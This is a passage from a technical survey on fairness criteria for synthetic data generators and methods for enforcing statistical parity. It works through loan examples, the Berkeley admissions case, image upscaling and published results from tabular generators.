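The closest fair dataset depends on the choice of d. Minimizing the KL divergence gives both groups an approval rate of 51%, which keeps the bank's overall rate. Minimizing the total variation distance, with the group shares held fixed, gives both groups a rate of 60%, because raising group B to 60% moves only 0.09 of the probability, while bringing both groups to 51% moves 0.126.

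Abroshan and colleagues prove a link between the labels and a predictor. If the labels satisfy parity and a predictor is wrong about a fraction ε of the synthetic records, the parity gap in its predictions for those records is at most

ε · (1/Q(A) + 1/Q(B)).

When the two groups make up 70% and 30% of the data, an error rate of 2% limits the gap to about 0.10. An error rate of 20% limits it only to 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not contain enough information for an accurate predictor.

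A dataset can have statistical parity in its labels and still lead to very unequal predictions. Suppose 60% of each group in a synthetic table are approved for a loan. In group A, the other columns don't help predict who is approved, so everyone has a 60% chance. In group B, half the people have jobs that give them a 90% chance, and the other half have a 30% chance. The most accurate predictor that uses group and job approves everyone whose chance is above 50%, which means all of A and half of B. The two groups' approval rates are equal in the labels but differ by 50 percentage points in the predictions.

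A stricter condition also covers the features. FairGAN, a generator from 2018, aims to make features and labels jointly independent of the group, so that any predictor based on those features satisfies parity on the synthetic data. Abroshan and colleagues split this requirement into two parts:

I(features, label; group) = I(label; group) + I(features; group | label).

Here I is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent. The term I(label; group) is zero when the labels satisfy parity. The other term is zero only if people with the same label have the same mix of features in both groups. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, the synthetic table would have to give both groups the same share of high incomes. Abroshan and colleagues see no natural motivation for this and think it discards useful information. The example with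 jobs suggests a motivation, since predictions can be unequal whenever the features differ between groups, but the resulting table would no longer describe either group.

DECAF instead calls a dataset fair if the best predictor trained on it is fair to real people. This definition is closer to what matters in practice, but Abroshan and colleagues object that it doesn't require the synthetic data to resemble the real data. For example, a table whose labels were assigned by coin toss would meet the definition.

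### Equal and proportional group shares

Some users care about who appears in the data, whatever their outcomes. Their condition is

Q(a) = R(a) for every group a,

where R is the reference distribution, either equal shares or shares proportional to a chosen population.

Changing a group's share of the dataset does not change the parity gap if each group's approval rate stays the same. If the bank raises B's share of the table from 30% to 50% and leaves the approval rates at 30% for B and 60% for the other group, B's share of the approved applicants rises from 18% to 33%, but the parity gap is still 0.30.

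Equal shares also depend on the choice of groups. Asian people make up half of a dataset with equal shares of White and Asian people, but two thirds of one with equal shares of White, South Asian and East Asian people. Proportional shares don't have this problem, because a dataset that matches the population's shares of South Asian and East Asian people also matches its share of Asian people.

### Parity within levels of a legitimate factor

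In autumn 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues investigated whether the university had discriminated against women. Departments made the decisions, so they compared men and women within each department. The six largest departments show what they found:

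| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But about half the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the overall rates as if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women.

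A reversal of this kind is called Simpson's paradox, and it suggests a conditional version of parity:

Q(admitted | a, d) = Q(admitted | d) for every group a and department d.

In the loan example, income could take the place of the department. Suppose the bank approves 65% of group A's high earners and 40% of its low earners. If 80% of A have high incomes, the overall approval rate is 60%. In a synthetic table with the same two rates for group B, where 40% have high incomes, B's overall approval rate is 50%. The parity gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the remaining gap is due to the difference in incomes. With these incomes, parity within income levels and parity overall can both hold only if income makes no difference to approval.

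Abroshan and colleagues build their generator around this condition and let the user choose the factors. With no factors, the condition is ordinary statistical parity. With every feature as a factor, it requires only that people with identical features have the same chance whichever group they are in. A decision based on postcode would satisfy this requirement, even if nearly everyone in some postcodes belonged to group B.

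Conditioning on a factor can also hide discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel about the Berkeley study, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) discusses it. An unrecorded quality, such as academic preparation, may influence both where people apply and whether they get in. For example, a department might admit 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of poorly prepared men, but only 60% of well-prepared women and 20% of poorly prepared women. If half the male applicants and all the female applicants are well prepared, the department admits 60% of each sex, so its admission rates show parity even though it treats women worse at every level of preparation.

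Bhadane and colleagues show that if no such hidden quality exists, several causal definitions of fairness lead to the same test, a check for parity within departments. If one may exist, the records can rule out much less. Their test for that case uses a set of inequalities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For each department, the share of all men who both applied there and were admitted is compared with the same share for women, and the larger is kept. The same is done for those who applied there and were rejected, and the two numbers are added. Under the test's assumptions, a sum above 1 would prove that sex directly affected the decisions. In the six largest departments, the highest sum is 0.32, so the Berkeley figures are compatible with decisions that ignored sex. However, the test is so lenient that the imaginary department above would also pass it.

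### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Abroshan and colleagues adapt this to a generator:

Q(Y_a = y | x, a) = Q(Y_a′ = y | x, a).

Both sides of the formula describe people from group a with features x. Y_a is their actual label, and Y_a′ is the label they would have had as members of group a′. They might have had a different income or job if they had grown up in another group, so applying the formula requires a causal model of how group membership affects the other columns.

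Suppose each borrower has an unrecorded skill, spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. People in A earn a high income if their skill is above 0.2, but those in B only if it is above 0.6. This gives high incomes to 80% of A and 40% of B, as before. If the bank approves exactly the people with high incomes, its decisions satisfy parity within income levels. Yet everyone with a skill between 0.2 and 0.6 would have received the opposite decision in the other group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose outcome would change in this way. Here it is 40%. If the bank instead approved everyone with a skill above 0.49, no decision would depend on the group, and the approval rate would be 51% in both groups.

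That rule satisfies both statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that this is generally so. It proves that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. But *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) maintains that counterfactual fairness doesn't always produce fairness between groups. The disagreement probably arises from the unrecorded qualities. If skill were distributed differently in A and B, a rule based on skill alone would still treat each person the same whichever group they were in, but it would approve the two groups at different rates.

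Bhadane and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity in the Berkeley admissions data, so the overall gap of 10 points would count as unfair. Kusner and colleagues offer a version of counterfactual fairness that exempts a chosen causal path, such as the one through choice of department. If there are no hidden common causes, testing for that version again means checking parity within departments.

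The loan table has no column for skill, and many causal models with different counterfactuals could have produced the same records. Calling a table counterfactually fair therefore requires defending a causal model.

### Why equalized odds needs a trusted label

Equalized odds requires a predictor to make mistakes equally often in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B) for y = 0 and y = 1.

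Here Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction. If the bank's decision serves as both, any dataset meets the condition, because the approval rate in each group is 100% among approved applicants and 0% among refused ones.

Equalized odds constrains a dataset if another column records what the decision should have been. Suppose an auditor knows that 70% of A and 50% of B would repay a loan. The bank approved 80% of the people in A who would repay and 13% of those who would not, so A's overall approval rate was 60%. If the same two rates applied to B, its overall approval rate would be 47%. Equalized odds would therefore allow a gap of 13 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, but not the bank's gap of 30.

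A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Recorded outcomes may also be biased. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give the example of criminal risk scores trained on recorded reoffending. Arrests are a biased proxy for crime, so equal error rates measured against those records could preserve the bias. Predictive parity, which requires each type of prediction, positive or negative, to be right equally often across groups, also needs a trusted label. Yeom and Tschantz also prove that it does not limit how much outcomes can differ between groups.

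### Equal fidelity and its conflict with parity

Equal fidelity compares synthetic records with real ones, so it needs no predictor. In its simplest form, it requires that

distance between Q(record | a) and P(record | a)

be the same for every group a. Andrey and colleagues give a more general definition based on usefulness. For each group, they measure how much is lost by using synthetic data instead of real data for some purpose, and they require that the losses differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose a classifier trained on real data is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and one trained on synthetic data is right about 85% and 75%. Both groups lose 5 points, so the generator passes, although the classifier still serves B less well. The earlier experiments with small groups and privacy noise show how often real generators fail this test.

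The ideal generator passes this test but misses statistical parity by 0.30. If a generator satisfies parity, its approval rate must differ from the recorded rate for at least one group. If its approval rate is s for both groups, its errors are |s − 0.60| and |s − 0.30|, which add up to at least 0.30.

| Synthetic data | Approved in A | Approved in B | Parity gap | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
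| Ideal generator | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0 points | 0 points |
| B raised to A's rate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 points | 30 points |
| A lowered to B's rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30 points | 0 points |
| Overall rate kept | 51% | 51% | 0 | 9 points | 21 points |
| Errors made equal | 45% | 45% | 0 | 15 points | 15 points |

The last row satisfies parity and has equal errors in the two groups' approval rates, so parity and equal fidelity can hold together. But both rates are wrong by 15 points. Parity conflicts with accuracy, and equal fidelity is worth little without accuracy. Even a partial correction reduces accuracy, since shrinking a gap from 0.30 to 0.10 requires errors that total at least 20 points across the two groups.

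Writers use the term "disparate impact" for both properties, which can hide this conflict. In US discrimination law, it concerns the ratio of the groups' approval rates, with exceptions for business necessity that the ratio doesn't reflect. Andrey and colleagues use the same term for unequal fidelity. The ideal generator's table has a ratio of 0.5, below the legal threshold of 0.8, but no disparate impact in their sense. The table that raises B's approval rate to 60% has a ratio of 1, but it does have disparate impact in their sense because it is accurate for A and 30 points off for B.

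### Generators that complete an uncertain input

Some generators fill in details missing from their input. An upscaler turns a blurred photograph into a sharp one, although many different faces could have produced the same blur. In 2020, an upscaler called PULSE turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a White man. Some people blamed unrepresentative training photographs. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) agree that such datasets are biased but argue that the algorithm widened the disparity.

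Counting the groups in the output isn't enough here. As *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) notes, a test of diversity alone ignores whether each output fits its input. Jalal and colleagues define four conditions, in which x is the original image, y the blurred version and x̂ the reconstruction:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | P(x̂ in a given x in a) is the same for every group a |
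| Proportional representation | P(x̂ in a) = P(x in a) |
| Conditional proportional representation | P(x̂ in a given y) = P(x in a given y), for every y |
| Symmetric pairwise error | P(x̂ in a and x in b) = P(x̂ in b and x in a) |

They illustrate the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs and the pictures are so blurred that they give no clue to the species. An upscaler could then follow one of these rules:

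| Rule | Dogs shown as dogs | Cats shown as cats | Dogs in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the likelier animal | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Draw from the posterior | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The posterior is the probability of each possible original given the blurred picture. Always choosing the more likely animal gives the most correct answers but produces no cats, just as a temperature of zero removes group B from the loan table. Flipping a coin to choose between cat and dog satisfies representation demographic parity but produces too many cats. Sampling from the posterior keeps the right proportions, but it reconstructs cats correctly much less often than dogs.

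No rule can avoid this choice unless the pictures identify the majority group with certainty. Let the majority's share be p, with p > 1/2, and suppose the upscaler is right about a fraction r of every group. At most a fraction 1 − r of the other groups can turn into the majority, so the majority's share of the output is at most

p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − r).

For this to reach p, r has to be 1. Any upscaler that makes mistakes therefore fails either representation demographic parity or proportional representation.

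Posterior sampling satisfies the other three conditions. Given the blurred picture, the original and the reconstruction are two independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change any probability. Across all the pictures, cats are therefore expected to become dogs as often as dogs become cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that posterior sampling is the only method that achieves conditional proportional representation for every way of dividing people into groups.

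They tested this with pictures reduced to 8 × 8 pixels and generators trained on different mixes of animals. The test pictures had the same mix as the training data, and a classifier labelled the results.

| Test pictures | Mistakes by PULSE | Mistakes by posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 125 cats, 500 dogs | 101 cats, 10 dogs | 70 cats, 59 dogs |
| 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 cat, 123 dogs | 71 cats, 94 dogs |

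PULSE was biased against whichever animal was rarer, which supports the argument that the algorithm added to the imbalance. Posterior sampling made roughly equal numbers of mistakes on each animal, but its error rate was 56% for cats (70 of 125) and 12% for dogs (59 of 500). Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of errors always mean a higher error rate for the smaller of two groups, and that people who want special attention for historically oppressed minorities may reject this standard.

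Giving cats and dogs equal weight before sampling would equalise the error rates, but someone has to choose the groups first. Jalal and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve representation demographic parity both when the groups are White and Asian and when they are White, South Asian and East Asian, if the pictures don't reliably distinguish the two Asian groups. None of the four conditions covers image quality, so an upscaler could meet them all while producing worse pictures of a minority.

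Posterior sampling is the ideal method for upscaling. It samples from the training distribution, restricted to images that fit the input. If Black people make up a smaller share of the training photographs than of the upscaler's users, the reconstructions will be skewed towards other groups. They will satisfy proportional representation with respect to the photographs but not the users.

### Whether the recorded differences are real

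Someone has to decide whether to preserve group B's lower approval rate as a fact or remove it as an injustice. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces many disputes about fairness to assumptions about qualities that nobody can observe directly. It distinguishes the construct space, which holds the qualities that ought to determine a decision, from the observed space, which holds the available measurements. For example, a college may care about applicants' determination but have only a survey score as a measure of it.

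Under the worldview Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", measurements are essentially accurate. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives a lending example, in which loan default is a good approximation of creditworthiness. Under "we're all equal", groups are essentially the same in the construct space, meaning the qualities the measurements are supposed to capture, so a large recorded difference comes from the way people were measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students.

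"We're all equal" also has a moral reading. On this reading, the groups may really differ today, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and the decision should not count those differences against anyone. The mathematics is the same for both readings. Evidence of a real difference can refute the factual claim but not the moral one, which depends on when in a person's life society should make opportunities equal.

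Friedler and colleagues prove that each worldview supports a different remedy. Giving similar decisions to people with similar records is fair to individuals if the measurements are accurate, and giving groups equal outcomes avoids discrimination if the groups are equal. But if the groups differ in ways that should count, equal outcomes can discriminate, because members of the better-qualified group then receive worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

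Yeom and Tschantz reach a related result by asking whether the disparity in a model's output exceeds the disparity in the underlying quality. They call any excess "disparity amplification". Bias amplification, by contrast, is measured against the training data. If the groups differ in creditworthiness by 30 points, the ideal loan generator amplifies nothing in either sense. If they don't differ at all, its entire gap of 0.30 is disparity amplification, even though the generator has added nothing to the gap in the bank's records. Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true and propose intermediate ones. Someone who believes 10 of the 30 points are real would object to any gap above 0.10.

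Faithful data can be useful even when the original records are unjust. An investigator who suspects the bank of discrimination needs to see the gap of 0.30, and a dataset with parity would hide it. Medical students who learn from synthetic patients need to see how often a disease occurs in each group. The case for faithful data is much weaker when a lender uses it to train a model that decides who gets a loan, since the model may repeat unjust refusals.

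For that use, an advantage of parity is that nobody has to identify which refusals were wrong. It suits people who distrust the labels or believe the groups should be treated as equal. The drawback is serious where a difference between the groups is real and relevant. Yeom and Tschantz mention predictions of physical strength, which would become useless if they had to be equal for men and women. They also cite work showing that a loan can harm borrowers who later default, so a higher approval rate doesn't always benefit the group.

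Conditional parity keeps the differences that a chosen factor explains and removes the rest. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* has a similar aim but uses a causal model. It transforms real records into what they would be in an imagined world without the differences its designers consider unjust, then treats people equally if they are equal in that world. Both approaches make the moral judgement explicit, because someone has to name the acceptable differences.

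The right factor depends on whose conduct is being judged. Berkeley's admissions committees didn't choose where women applied, so it is reasonable to judge them by comparing men and women within departments. But Bickel and colleagues attributed the pattern of applications to women's upbringing and education, which had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Anyone judging the whole path to graduate school would have to count that steering against it. Income raises the same difficulty at the bank. The remaining gap of 0.10 is fair only if the difference in incomes is fair. If employers underpaid people in group B, a dataset with parity within income levels passes that injustice on.

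## How generators are made to satisfy statistical parity

If a user decides to remove the difference between the groups, the generator's target is the distribution nearest to P that satisfies parity. In the loan table, both groups then have an approval rate of 60% if distance is measured by total variation, and 51% if it is measured by KL divergence.

### The nearest fair loan table

Keep the groups at 70% and 30% of the table and give both the approval rate s. For any s between 0.30 and 0.60, the total variation distance from P is

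0.70 · (0.60 − s) + 0.30 · (s − 0.30) = 0.33 − 0.40 · s.

The distance falls as s rises, because lowering A's rate by one point changes more records than raising B's by one point. With two groups, the distance is therefore always smallest when s equals the larger group's rate.

In the KL divergence, the only part that depends on s is

−0.51 · log s − 0.49 · log(1 − s),

which is smallest at the overall approval rate. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a change, so a moderate change to both groups costs less than a large change to one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, prove the general result: the nearest distribution without any dependence draws each person's outcome from the overall distribution, whatever the person's group. The minimum equals the mutual information between group and decision in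 the bank's own records. By this measure, the price of parity is exactly the dependence that has to go.

For 10,000 applicants, the possible tables look like this:

| Common approval rate | B's refusals turned into approvals | A's approvals turned into refusals | Total approvals | Records changed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 900 | 0 | 6,000 | 9% | 0.055 |
| 51% | 630 | 630 | 5,100 | 12.6% | 0.039 |
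| 30% | 0 | 2,100 | 3,000 | 21% | 0.134 |

At 60%, nobody in group A loses a loan, but the bank lends to 900 more people. At 51%, the bank lends to the same number of people as before, but 630 people in group A lose loans. A regulator, a shareholder and an applicant could reasonably disagree about which rate is better. An engineer chooses between the two rates by picking a loss function, perhaps without realizing it.

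A neural network can seldom satisfy statistical parity exactly, so most methods minimise a weighted sum, (distance from P) + λ · (unfairness), where the user sets λ. These methods differ mainly in how they measure unfairness. DECAF instead removes links from a causal graph.

### A second discriminator

Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, measure unfairness with an extra discriminator. The generator receives a group and some random noise and produces the other columns. One discriminator compares the complete record with real ones, as in any GAN. The other sees a generated record without its group column and guesses the group. The generator trains to fool both, and against the best possible discriminators it minimises, apart from a constant,

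2 · JSD(P, Q) + 2λ · JSD(Q_A, Q_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the distributions of the generated records within each group. Both terms can be zero only if the real records already look the same in both groups. Otherwise the generator settles on a compromise. For the loan table with λ = 1, the best compromise has approval rates of about 53% and 47%, which leaves a gap of 0.05. The gap disappears only as λ grows without limit.

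Xu and Zhang used λ = 1 on the Adult data, in which the gap between men's and women's rates of high income is 0.199. An ordinary GAN reproduced a gap of 0.180, and FairGAN reduced it to 0.041. FairGAN also aims to keep the other columns from revealing a person's sex, which is a stricter goal than parity, and it only partly succeeded. A linear classifier that predicted sex from those columns had an average error of 15% on the real records and 39% on FairGAN's, where 50% would mean that the columns reveal nothing about sex. The weight on realism explains some of the remaining information about sex, and the discriminator may also have missed patterns that another classifier can find.

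Two simpler designs, which amount to filling in the sex column at random, reduced the gap in the table to 0.003 and 0.006, far better than FairGAN. But when a linear classifier trained on such a table made predictions for real people, the gap in its predictions was 0.158, barely below the 0.178 from training on real data. Training on FairGAN's table gave a gap of 0.046. Randomizing the sex column hides the disparity from an audit of the table, but occupation and other columns still carry it.

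### A penalty on the gap

It is simpler to compute the parity gap in each batch of generated records and add it to the loss. Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, do this with a Wasserstein GAN, a more stable kind in which a "critic" gives records a realism score instead of a probability. They first train the generator for realism alone, over 40 to 195 passes through the data. For another 5 to 30 passes, it then minimises

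−(average critic score) − λ · (B's approval rate − A's approval rate).

The penalty uses the signed gap between the groups' approval rates, so it keeps falling as B's rate rises past A's. Suppose the critic's term in the loss equals the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data. Raising B's approval rate by one point then increases that term by 0.3 points and reduces the penalty by λ points. With λ = 0.2, the generator leaves the rates unchanged. With λ = 0.5, each increase in B's rate lowers the total loss, even past parity, and the best generator approves everyone in B and 60% of A. If the penalty used the absolute value of the gap, the generator would stop at parity. The generator described in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) uses the same signed difference.

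In practice the second phase is short enough to end near parity, but not reliably. Rajabi and Garibay trained each generator five times:

| Dataset | Gap in real data | Gap in synthetic data, mean ± standard deviation | Gap in a decision tree's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.195 | 0.009 ± 0.027 | 0.082 |
| Bank marketing | 0.126 | 0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.060 |
| COMPAS | 0.258 | 0.009 ± 0.102 | 0.208 |
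| Law school | 0.302 | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.153 |

COMPAS contains risk scores for criminal defendants. Its gap averaged 0.009 over five runs with a spread of 0.102, so some runs must have overshot and reversed the gap. A user who generates a single table could therefore get a gap far from zero. COMPAS also has the worst result in the last column, which is for a decision tree trained on the synthetic data. Rajabi and Garibay attribute this to a proxy column, the defendant's level of supervision, which has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score and which the penalty does not apply to.

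In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021), Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup added a similar penalty to a commercial generator from Mostly AI. The loss is a weighted sum of an accuracy term and a term proportional to the deviation from parity. On Adult, averaged over 50 runs, the rate of high incomes fell from 30% to 25% for men and rose from 10% to 22% for women, which raised the ratio of the women's rate to the men's from 0.33 to 0.88. The overall share of high earners stayed the same. Both groups moved towards the overall rate, as they do in the loan table at 51%, so part of the correction came from recording a smaller share of men as high earners.

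To test for proxies, Tiwald and colleagues added an artificial column that was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the synthetic data, the column was still correlated with sex, but its correlation with income had mostly disappeared. This was an easy case, because the column was connected with income only through sex. A real proxy such as occupation also affects income directly, and the COMPAS result suggests that a penalty on the labels does not remove such a column's influence.

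### Reweighting the training records

Another approach leaves the loss alone and changes how much each training record counts. If the table has columns for group a and decision y, the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

makes the two independent. In the loan table, an approved applicant from B counts 1.7 times and a refused one 0.7 times, while the weights in A are 0.85 for approval and 1.225 for refusal. An ideal generator trained on the weighted records learns the table with 51% approval in both groups.

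Photographs usually have no group column. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, replace it with a small reference dataset that has the desired mix. They train a classifier to tell whether a picture came from the reference set or from the large biased one. If c(x) is its probability that picture x came from the reference set, and it saw equal numbers from both, the weight is

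w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

If a biased set is 90% women and a reference set is 50% women, the best classifier gives a picture of a man c = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, without needing gender labels. The picture therefore gets a weight of c/(1 − c) = 5, while a picture of a woman gets a weight of 0.56.

Experiments on this mix used faces from CelebA and reference sets between 10% and 100% of the size of the biased set. A GAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces. Weighting the combined data brought the generated gender shares 49% closer to the reference, on average, than counting every picture equally. When the biased set had 80% women, the improvement was 24%. Image quality fell slightly in both cases.

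The method shifts the generator's output towards the composition of the reference set. A reference set with equal numbers of men and women corrects the group shares, but the outcomes within each group stay as they were unless the reference set also has parity in outcomes. A weight of five repeats what the few available photographs of men contain rather than supplying new men, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the added faces vary less. If a group is missing from the biased set, weighting can't add it.

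### TABFAIRGDT: fairness in the leaves of a tree

*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) generates tables with decision trees instead of deep networks. A decision tree sorts records by a series of questions into groups of similar records, called leaves. The generator draws values for the first column according to their frequencies in the real data. For each later column, it fits a tree that predicts the column from the earlier ones, runs each synthetic record through the tree, and draws the new value from the real values in the leaf the record reaches. It generates the sensitive attribute after the other features and the outcome last, and applies a fairness correction only to the outcome.

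The correction asks what would happen if a leaf's predicted outcome were reversed. Imagine a leaf that holds 14% of group A and 4% of group B, and in which the bank approved 55% of the applicants. A predictor that chooses the likelier decision approves everyone there. Refusing them all would cut the gap in its predictions by 10 percentage points. The leaf contains 11% of all applicants, so the predictor's accuracy would fall by 0.11 · (0.55 − 0.45), or 1.1 points. The algorithm ranks the leaves by how much gap they remove per point of accuracy lost, and selects them from the top until the predicted gap is gone. It then changes the approval probability p in each selected leaf to

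(1 − λ) · p + λ · (1 − p).

At λ = 0.3, a probability of 80% becomes 62%. At λ = 1 the two outcomes swap probabilities, so the leaf in the example goes from 55% approvals to 45%. (The paper also describes a complete switch to 0% or 100%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The drop from 55% to 45% is enough to reverse the likelier decision, but it narrows the gap in the table's own labels by only one point. TABFAIRGDT therefore targets the predictions of a later model, and the table it produces doesn't have to satisfy parity itself.

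Panagiotou and colleagues compared it with five other methods on six datasets of 19,000 to 95,000 records. They trained a standard classifier, LightGBM, on each synthetic table and tested it on one third of the real records, which they had withheld from the generators. The closest competing method was TabularARGN, a neural network from Mostly AI that also corrects only the final column.

| Dataset | Gap, real data | Gap, TABFAIRGDT | Gap, TabularARGN | AUROC, real data | AUROC, TABFAIRGDT |
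|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| Bank marketing | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| KDD census | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| Utah incomes | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| Alabama incomes | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.857 | 0.844 |

On average, TABFAIRGDT reduced the gap by 48% and AUROC by less than 2%. TabularARGN had the smaller gap on three of the six datasets, so TABFAIRGDT's advantage is its consistency. Most of the other methods failed on at least one dataset. On the KDD census data, TabFairGAN raised the gap from 0.046 to 0.181. PreFair, which also protects privacy, failed on two datasets. Where it worked, it reduced the gap by about two thirds but lowered AUROC by 16%.

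The trees are also fast, taking 1 second on an ordinary processor to fit and sample a table with 10 columns and 10,000 rows. TabularARGN took 11 seconds, TabFairGAN took 72, and CuTS, another neural network, took 883, even though every method that could use a graphics card had one. The advantage over TabularARGN shrinks for large tables because the trees have to generate the columns one after another.

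Confining the correction to the last column also helps avoid implausible combinations of values, such as pregnant men in a medical table. The Adult data contain no male wives or female husbands. TabularARGN, TabFairGAN, CuTS and PreFair all generated some, but TABFAIRGDT generated none. Such records may even make a later predictor look fairer, because they make a person's sex harder to infer.

### Diffusion and language models

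Several recent methods correct the sampling step of a diffusion model, as StayFair does for images. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* assigns each synthetic person to one of two groups with equal probability, then generates the rest of the record for that group. The paper says that this enforces parity "by construction", but changing only the group shares does not change the parity gap. It also says that guidance brings the groups closer together, but its experiments used a guidance scale of 1, which is ordinary sampling, and a higher scale exaggerates what distinguishes each group.

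The measurements support this objection. Averaged over Adult, Bank marketing and COMPAS, the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.46 after training on real data and 0.70 after training on the method's output. The higher ratio is still well short of parity, which would be 1, and below the legal threshold of 0.8. The AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.86 for TabSyn, a diffusion model without correction. Lost information is the more likely source of the improved ratio, since a predictor that has learned little has less basis for treating the groups differently. The ratio also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24. FairTabDDPM, which adds a fairness penalty to a diffusion model's loss, kept the AUROC at 0.85 but reached a ratio of only 0.48.

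A language model that writes table rows offers a more direct handle, because it assigns an explicit probability to every value. Li, Liu and colleagues have it write the protected attributes first and the sensitive outcomes next, and they change only that second step. The new probability of an outcome is a mixture:

λ · (overall probability) + (1 − λ) · (probability given the group).

For the loan table, λ = 0.5 gives approval rates of 55.5% and 40.5%, half the original gap, and λ = 1 gives 51% in both groups. A small network learns how large λ should be for each group, and the user can later adjust the balance between fairness and fidelity without retraining. *FairTabGen* (2025) instead prompts a language model with fairness constraints and less than 1% of the source data. The paper reports gains in fairness on health records but also a skewed racial mix, and the results are hard to reproduce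 because the method relies on GPT-4o.

*Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabSSD, a system in which the language model never sees the records. TabSSD fits decision trees to the data and gives the model a summary of which columns predict which. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, then writes a Python program that generates the table, and the program runs on the data holder's own computer. Anyone who can read the program can edit it. For the Adult dataset, the researchers deleted sex from the list of columns that determine occupation and added a line that adjusts the probability of high income by sex. These edits roughly halved the parity gap, from 16.3 to 8.1 percentage points, and reduced a measure of association between sex and occupation from 0.42 to 0.19, with little loss of fidelity overall. The advantage of this approach is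 that others can see the policy choice in the code and dispute it, though the researchers present it as a demonstration, not a general remedy.

### The price in accuracy

Some of the accuracy these methods lose is unrelated to fairness, because any synthetic table is an imperfect copy of the real data. Two of the studies make it possible to roughly separate this loss from the loss due to parity. In Xu and Zhang's tests on Adult, a linear classifier classified 84.7% of real people correctly after training on real data, 83.6% after training on an ordinary GAN's data and 82.2% after training on FairGAN's. The corresponding figures for Rajabi and Garibay's decision trees are about 81%, 78.3% and 77.3%. Parity itself therefore lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points, which is no more than many users already accept when they use synthetic data.

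Accuracy understates the loss in predictive performance, however, because three quarters of people in Adult have low incomes and are easy to classify. In the study by Tiwald and colleagues, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 85.5% to 84.1%. The F1 score, which reflects how well a model finds high earners without wrongly flagging others, fell from 67.0% to 59.8%. All these scores are also measured against the recorded incomes, so a model that stops reproducing the gap scores lower even where the gap was unjust.

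Adding privacy noise raises the question of which step should come first. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FFPDG*, combined a fair distribution with three private generators in both orders, and measured the average gap in the predictions of eight kinds of classifier:

| Private generator | Fairness step first | Fairness step last |
|---|---|---|
| DP-WGAN | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.11 | 0.16 |
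| RON-Gauss | 0.07 | 0.40 |

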